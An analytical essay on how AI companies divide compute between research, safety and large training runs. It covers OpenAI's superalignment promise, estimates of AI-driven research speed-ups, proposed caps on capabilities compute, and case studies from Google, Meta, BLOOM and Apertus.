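That summer, OpenAI told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which said the compute was for the problem the new team was working on. The broader definition also makes the commitment much easier to meet, since any company that releases models does a lot of work it could call safety. If monitoring counts, then at the 20% overhead OpenAI gives for it, a sixth of the total compute for monitored inference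 would be safety work, even without any safety research experiments.

For researchers to rely on it, the promise would have needed to specify a fixed number of chip-hours per quarter and which chips, and somebody outside the research leadership would have needed the power to enforce it. Without these, the team had to compete for GPUs like any other team, against projects whose benefits to the company would come sooner and be easier to show.

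### When AI makes researchers more productive

Experiments need both ideas and chips. One way to describe the balance comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

**research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45**

Labour here means researchers' work, including whatever AI adds to it, and compute means the compute available for experiments. The formula gives the pace of algorithmic improvement at a given moment. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling only one raises it by less.

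Greenblatt was responding to Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model. The company did not define the gain precisely. Greenblatt takes it to mean that AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The claim that staff would take four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI is much weaker, since some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick.

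Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a wide range plausible:

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Pace with 4 times the labour | Pace with 4 times both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.1 times | 4 times |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.5 times | 4 times |

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so a 2.1-fold gain in research makes AI improve about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt doubted that the fourfold figure was true in the demanding sense and guessed about 1.55 instead. By the same arithmetic, that would speed up AI progress by only 18%.

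The formula also implies that the progress gained from one more chip is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If AI quadruples researchers' output, each extra chip for experiments yields 2.1 times as much progress as before. A company that was indifferent between giving its last chip to research or to customers should now give it to research, and keep adding chips until experiment compute has also quadrupled, provided each new chip costs no more than the last.

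AI that does research therefore increases the demand for research compute. As a result, final training runs may lose chips, at least for a time. They may gain some later, because better algorithms make each FLOP of a final run more valuable.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI

The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Its researchers examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

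The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR calls the 80% figure tentative and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The researchers could state their main conclusions freely, but much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR takes no payment for its evaluations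 and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that compute for experiments might explain it. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them proportionally more chips, and those chips would explain part of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's formula, when labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying the 55% share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

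Tadepalli's figure depends on chips staying the same price as the company buys more, but Anthropic paid a higher price for its extra short-term compute. Suppose the cost of the next chip doubles whenever experiment compute doubles. A company whose researchers become four times as productive should then expand that compute only about 1.6-fold, and labour would account for about 78% of the gain instead of 55%. AI would account for 62% of the acceleration.

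When productivity rises suddenly, a company's compute may lag behind while it waits for new chips, so time matters as well as price. Anthropic could have moved chips from other work sooner, but during the summer that would have meant turning away customers.

A harder problem is that the formula ignores how much more difficult it becomes to find new ideas as researchers use up the easy ones. If experiment compute has grown fourfold a year, the rate You found for Anthropic's total compute spending, the formula predicts that compute alone would speed up research 1.9-fold every year. That would account for nearly all of the recent acceleration, leaving almost none to attribute to AI. The pace would also have nearly doubled in each earlier year, but Epoch AI's capabilities index shows only one comparable change for the industry before 2026, in 2024. Some of the growth in compute must therefore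 have gone into maintaining the old pace. Experiment compute could explain an acceleration only if it had grown faster than before, and Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether it did.

The formula may also have the wrong shape. It assumes that a company can keep making up for scarce chips by adding labour, so that 40 times the labour yields 7.6 times the progress. If ideas are worthless until someone tests them, adding labour alone should stop helping much sooner. In a common alternative with the same weights, where labour substitutes for compute half as easily, four times the labour yields 1.7 times the progress, and no amount of labour yields more than 2.2 times. This might be why Anthropic once estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, a claim Greenblatt found very hard to believe. The advice about allocation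 still holds, because in any version of the formula where doubling both inputs doubles progress, a company facing constant prices should expand compute in step with labour.

The dispute is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made them useful, then without AI neither the labour nor the chips would have grown, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli divides the credit between labour and chips. This is more useful to anyone who wants to slow research down, because it shows how much a limit on research compute might achieve.

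### Capping the share that goes to capabilities

In November 2026 several researchers proposed such a limit. An earlier, similar proposal from IFP, a think tank, would apply only after automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the risky research to safety or new applications.

The November proposals begin with disclosure. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on knowing what companies use their chips for. For example, a rule that delays the internal use of new models fails if a company can run the models on unmonitored chips.

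*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a company could track and report its compute use. The company would log every job with the chips and hours it used, who started it, and what code and data it ran. It would classify each job using a mixture of AI and human judgement, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. Each report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. These would be chosen in proportion to their compute, so a large mislabelled project would probably be included.

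The company would then shift compute away from capabilities. In an invented example, the share for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and that it should be used to agree on something more lasting.

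Greenblatt's formula suggests that cutting capabilities compute from 66% of a fleet to 15% would slow algorithmic research by about half if labour stayed the same, or by 36% to 65% across the range of exponents in the table. But because the cap is a percentage, the compute it allows grows with the fleet. If the fleet keeps growing fourfold a year, 15% of it will equal 66% of the original fleet after about 13 months.

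Deciding which compute counts is the difficult part. Larsen and Dean include any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and concede that they can't define this sharply. For example, training a model to admit when it doesn't know something makes it both safer and a better product. Likewise, OpenAI would have learned about both risk and performance from the small reinforcement learning runs it studied while its largest one was on hold.

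Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that counting everything an AI company does would be a simple and robust definition. They reject it because it would leave companies no room to do more safety research, and because serving the public spreads both access to AI and knowledge of what it can do. Their narrower definition errs towards counting harmless projects as capabilities work rather than missing ones that advance capabilities, but they don't worry about activities that take little compute.

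That last choice could become a weakness if AI makes researchers much more productive, because some valuable work, such as reasoning about which experiment to run next, may need few chips compared with a training run. Companies would also have a strong incentive to redescribe their projects, because a cap would reward every developer for defining safety broadly, as the Superalignment promise rewarded OpenAI.

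Companies could also move the work elsewhere, for instance by paying another firm to run experiments on that firm's chips. Larsen and Dean list this among the evasions that worry them most. They believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

Such a cap would allow a very large training run. Fifteen percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Running for 8.6 months at Meta's speed, they could deliver 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times the compute of Grok 4. But the run would use the whole allowance, so the company would have to stop nearly all its other capabilities experiments until the run finished.

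## Bringing researchers and compute together on one project

A company that puts most of its research chips into one training run has to stop much of its other work. Concentration here means that many people give up separate projects, and the chips for them, in favour of a single run. A company can own a million accelerators without concentrating them if it spreads them over thousands of small jobs. Dividing compute fairly is not concentration either, because nobody can do a very large run if every researcher keeps an equal share.

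### A hundred researchers with 100 accelerators each

If 100 researchers each controlled 100 H100s for a year, each could train a model with 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Meta's training speed. One run on all 10,000 chips would use 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, the large model's loss would be about 21% lower than each small model's, and the small models could not be combined to match it.

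Suppose each separate project is worth 1 to the researcher who does it. The large run needs every chip and is worth 300, shared equally among the 100 researchers.

| What the other 99 researchers do | Value of keeping one's chips | Value of giving them up |
|---|---|---|
| All keep their chips | 1 | 0 |
| 98 give them up | 1 | 0 |
| All 99 give them up | 1 | 3 |

Everyone would be three times better off if everyone joined the project, but whoever joins first gets nothing unless all the others follow. Joining first makes sense only if the chance that the others will all follow is above one in three. With 99 colleagues deciding independently, each would have to be at least 98.9% likely to join. If each were 95% likely to join, the chance that all 99 would do so would be only 0.6%.

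Another difficulty would arise if the run needed only 8,000 chips, because once 80 researchers had joined, the remaining 20 could keep their own projects and still use the finished model.

A leader who assigns all 10,000 chips to one run removes the risk that a researcher joins it alone. The company then gets 300 instead of 100 if the run works and nothing if it fails. A hundred separate projects would almost never all fail. On average, the single run is better only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of working.

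### Google Brain's credit market

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI during the early work on its GPT models, then spent about a year leading language model research at Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he blames the failure partly on how Brain allocated its chips. Researchers received credits to spend on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work.

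While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan expected Google to do it first. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design that GPT models use, and Google had far more compute. One of the inventors, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs. At market prices, that would have cost about half of all the credits, much more than 20 colleagues had between them.

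OpenAI instead chose a few large scientific goals and put its people and compute behind them, whether or not the methods were new. The GPT-2 paper, which Luan helped write, described the model in about a paragraph because the design was standard, and he expected established researchers to hate it. OpenAI still left some room for researchers' own ideas. Luan describes a research leader as a "portfolio allocator" who moves resources towards ideas that are starting to work and closes down some of the others.

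Two other former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, describe the market similarly in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report. But Goldie says researchers did pool their credits, and used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Brain's co-founder, Jeff Dean, told Latent Space in 2026 that he would "somewhat agree" with Luan's explanation, but he put more emphasis on Google having several teams building similar models.

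Luan worked inside the market only after leaving OpenAI, so his account of why Google had failed earlier is partly an inference. Google had also managed at least one very large run by then. In early 2020 it presented Meena, a chatbot that Patel and Nishball (2023) say was briefly the best large language model in the world. They say GPT-3, released a few months later, took more than 4,000 times as much compute, which is far too high if they mean 4,000 times as much as Meena. Google's paper on Meena describes 30 days of training on 2,048 TPU cores, or 1,024 chips. At 30–50% utilisation, that is 1.0–1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

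Google could therefore gather enough chips for a training run a third to a half the size of GPT-3's. It was slower to follow up, and released the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, in 2022, a year before it reorganised its labs. The credit market may have delayed large runs, but it did not prevent them.

### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

DeepMind, Google's other main lab, was based in London and had its own language models. Brain was building language models too, and other Google teams were working on models that handled images as well as text. Dean wrote a short memo calling this division stupid because it split up Google's best people and ideas as well as its chips. The memo led to Gemini, a single model for all these purposes.

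Google merged the two labs in April 2023 under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "one focused team" with Google's computing resources would make faster progress (Alba and Love, 2023). Gemini's leaders give the same reason in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Shazeer, by then a co-lead, says that one unified team is much better than five small ones. Dean recalls that the eight-hour time difference between London and California made the merger harder.

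A year later, Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the merger had helped speed up Gemini. Google had also combined its machine learning infrastructure teams, partly to allocate compute better. But this set back researchers outside the main project. According to Dai, a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their projects. Google still has a pool of chips for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks when Google trains a large model.

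Some researchers left Google. Dai decided he could not get enough compute there to improve how models reason about images, so he founded a company. Google offered Goldie more compute to stay, but she left and says she found about as much outside. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to the stages after pretraining. He left in 2024 to start a company with a colleague who also believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, which proved them right about reinforcement learning.

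Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report. In April 2026, three years after the merger, Google co-founder Sergey Brin was still urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. By August, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding.

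That month, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the lab. Dean was leaving to start a company. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, citing departures and poor compute allocation.

This judgement was premature. Google showed Gemini 4 to a small group of cybersecurity partners at the end of September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). About a month later it announced the most capable version, Carbon, which had the best benchmark results in the industry at the time, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026). The merger has given Google a model that can take the lead but not keep it. It is hard to say how much of either result is due to the merger, since Google's spending on compute rose enormously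 over the same years.

### Meta's reorganisation of 2025

Meta concentrated its work differently, by building a small new group and giving it a great deal of compute. The trigger was Llama 4, which Alexandr Wang describes as an internal disappointment in an interview summarised in 龙's *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*. Wang ran the data company Scale AI before Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and he became Meta's chief AI officer.

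*Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the new organisation took in Meta's existing model and product teams and its fundamental research lab. Zuckerberg's memo (published by Fortune, 2025) also described a "small talent-dense" group within it that would start on a new generation of models and aim to reach the frontier in about a year. He argued that Meta's business could pay for much more compute than smaller labs had. Meta planned to keep working on the next Llama models in parallel, so it did not initially put everything into one project.

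By August 2025 Wang oversaw thousands of people across the organisation, and Fortune (2025) reported another reshuffle in which Meta was said to be shutting down at least one team. The biggest change was in compute per researcher, which SemiAnalysis expected to go from scarce to extremely abundant.

Meta released the first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*). Six months later, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented a larger advance, a model with state-of-the-art results on personal and professional tasks for AI agents. Meta therefore took somewhat longer than Zuckerberg's "next year or so" to release what it calls a frontier model.

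Zuckerberg said in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The investment produced competitive models, but Meta changed its leaders, researchers, compute and product plans at about the same time, so any of these changes could explain the improvement.

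### Does a very large run need central direction?

The argument for central direction has three steps:

1. A frontier run cannot be usefully divided into smaller ones.
2. Researchers have no incentive to pool their chips voluntarily.
3. Somebody with authority must therefore assign the chips to one run.

The final training run cannot be divided. Even when a developer spreads it over several sites, every site trains the same model, so the researchers still have to agree on what to train.

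Preparing for a large run is different, because much of the progress behind it comes from small experiments. The transformer, for example, was developed at Google in 2017, when researchers there had a lot of freedom, and the larger version of the original model was trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs. OpenAI later concentrated its resources on GPT-3, which depended on this result from a much less concentrated organisation. Patel and Han found that data and recipes together made training about 44 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, so a company could lose a lot by stopping its other research too early.

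The claim about incentives is too strong, because Goldie and her colleagues did pool compute credits, at least on a small scale. The hundred researchers in the example could also sign a pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs, so nobody would risk giving up chips for nothing. They would still have to agree on whose idea to train and who would get credit for the work, which is probably harder at a lab where careers depend on publishing one's own work.

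A company can also change researchers' incentives to join a shared project. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that researchers at top labs join the big training run to get compute, promotion and a share of the glory, and because they may otherwise get no accelerators. Dai says that researchers who want more chips now choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. These incentives make it easier to pool people and compute, but they also discourage the kind of research that produced the transformer.

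Researchers may need a leader to get them to pool their chips, but that leader may choose badly. Before they merged, DeepMind and Brain both belonged to Google, and DeepMind had the more top-down structure, yet it did not build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Llama 4 Behemoth and GPT-4.5 were concentrated efforts with disappointing results.

A leader can choose better by running small tests before concentrating compute on one project. Suppose the leader in the earlier example would pick a successful project only a quarter of the time without tests. The large run would be worth 75 on average, less than the 100 from separate projects. If spending the first tenth of the year on small tests raised the chance to a half, the run would be worth 0.9 × 300 × 0.5 = 135 on average. Testing first is close to what Luan recommends, since a portfolio allocator needs several ideas to choose from.

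The evidence therefore supports giving somebody the power to stop other projects when a large run is ready, but not the power to choose all the research that comes before it.

### BLOOM

Researchers from many organisations can also work on one model. The best-known example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience collaboration trained in 2022. Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries. They divided into about 30 working groups, whose tasks included selecting texts, evaluating the model and writing a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses.

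French research agencies provided computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The training run took 117 days on 384 A100 GPUs. BigScience avoided the problem of the hundred researchers because its participants had no chips to give up. They received one grant for one model, and they used smaller experiments to decide on its design. They called their paper on those experiments *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*

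The training itself needed far fewer people than the project as a whole. Repairing a stalled run at night can't be divided among a thousand volunteers the way collecting texts in dozens of languages can. Stas Bekman, an engineer who worked on the training run, wrote in 2022 that Hugging Face had assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to it, with help from engineers at NVIDIA, Microsoft and the supercomputing centre.

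BLOOM could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and anyone could download it. On English tests it was about as good as older English models and worse than newer ones. Training it took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-3 had taken two years earlier. BLOOM showed that an open collaboration could finish a run of that size, but the model did not reach the frontier.

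### Apertus and the growing gap

Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, had more compute and a more conventional organisation. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 NVIDIA GH200 chips. They published the weights, training data and methods.

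By the rule of 6, this took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Meta had released in 2024. Public projects have grown quickly, but companies' runs have grown much faster:

| Public model | Compute (FLOP) | Large company run | Compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 |
| Apertus, 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 79 |

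Better coordination would not close this gap. The Swiss supercomputer, Alps, has about 10,750 GH200 chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken more than three years on all of them, at the speed per chip that Meta reached with H100s. Apertus's developers wanted to build a model that outsiders could inspect and that worked in languages companies tend to neglect, rather than to match Grok 4. They report that it approaches the best fully open models on multilingual tests.

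### Proposals for a national or international project

A government could afford much more than the Swiss universities. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence before China does. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a project combining American companies' chips with spending on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. Epoch AI had earlier expected runs of that size to be feasible by 2030.

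Supporters of a national project think that the first country to build such a system will gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice a project of that size and respond, possibly with sabotage. Wang joined Meta three months later to lead the company's own concentrated effort.

The US government compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in the November 2025 order that created it. The programme connects government supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on many problems, but it does not merge the AI companies or direct the nation's chips towards one frontier training run.

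Other proposals are international. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a multinational consortium to develop the most advanced AI, with a moratorium on such development everywhere else. The main attraction is safety, because a project with no competitors could slow down without losing a race. The drawbacks are that no independent competitor would be there to expose mistakes in its research, and that whoever controlled the consortium would have enormous power.

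European supporters of a "CERN for AI" usually want a shared laboratory like the particle physics centre near Geneva. Countries share CERN's collider because none of them wanted to pay for it alone and its results have little immediate commercial or military value. Frontier AI has both, so governments and companies have more reason to keep their best work to themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a joint project devoted to safety research. The paper warns that such a project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and that those companies might refuse to share their models for security reasons.

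Combining existing fleets would also add relatively little compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had between about 3.7 million and 5.2 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimates, only a little more than twice what the largest of them had alone. If training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling it equals about five months of growth. A company willing to stop enough of its other work could increase the size of its largest run far more than it could by merging with its rivals, since a run like Grok 4's would take only about 2% of OpenAI's yearly compute.
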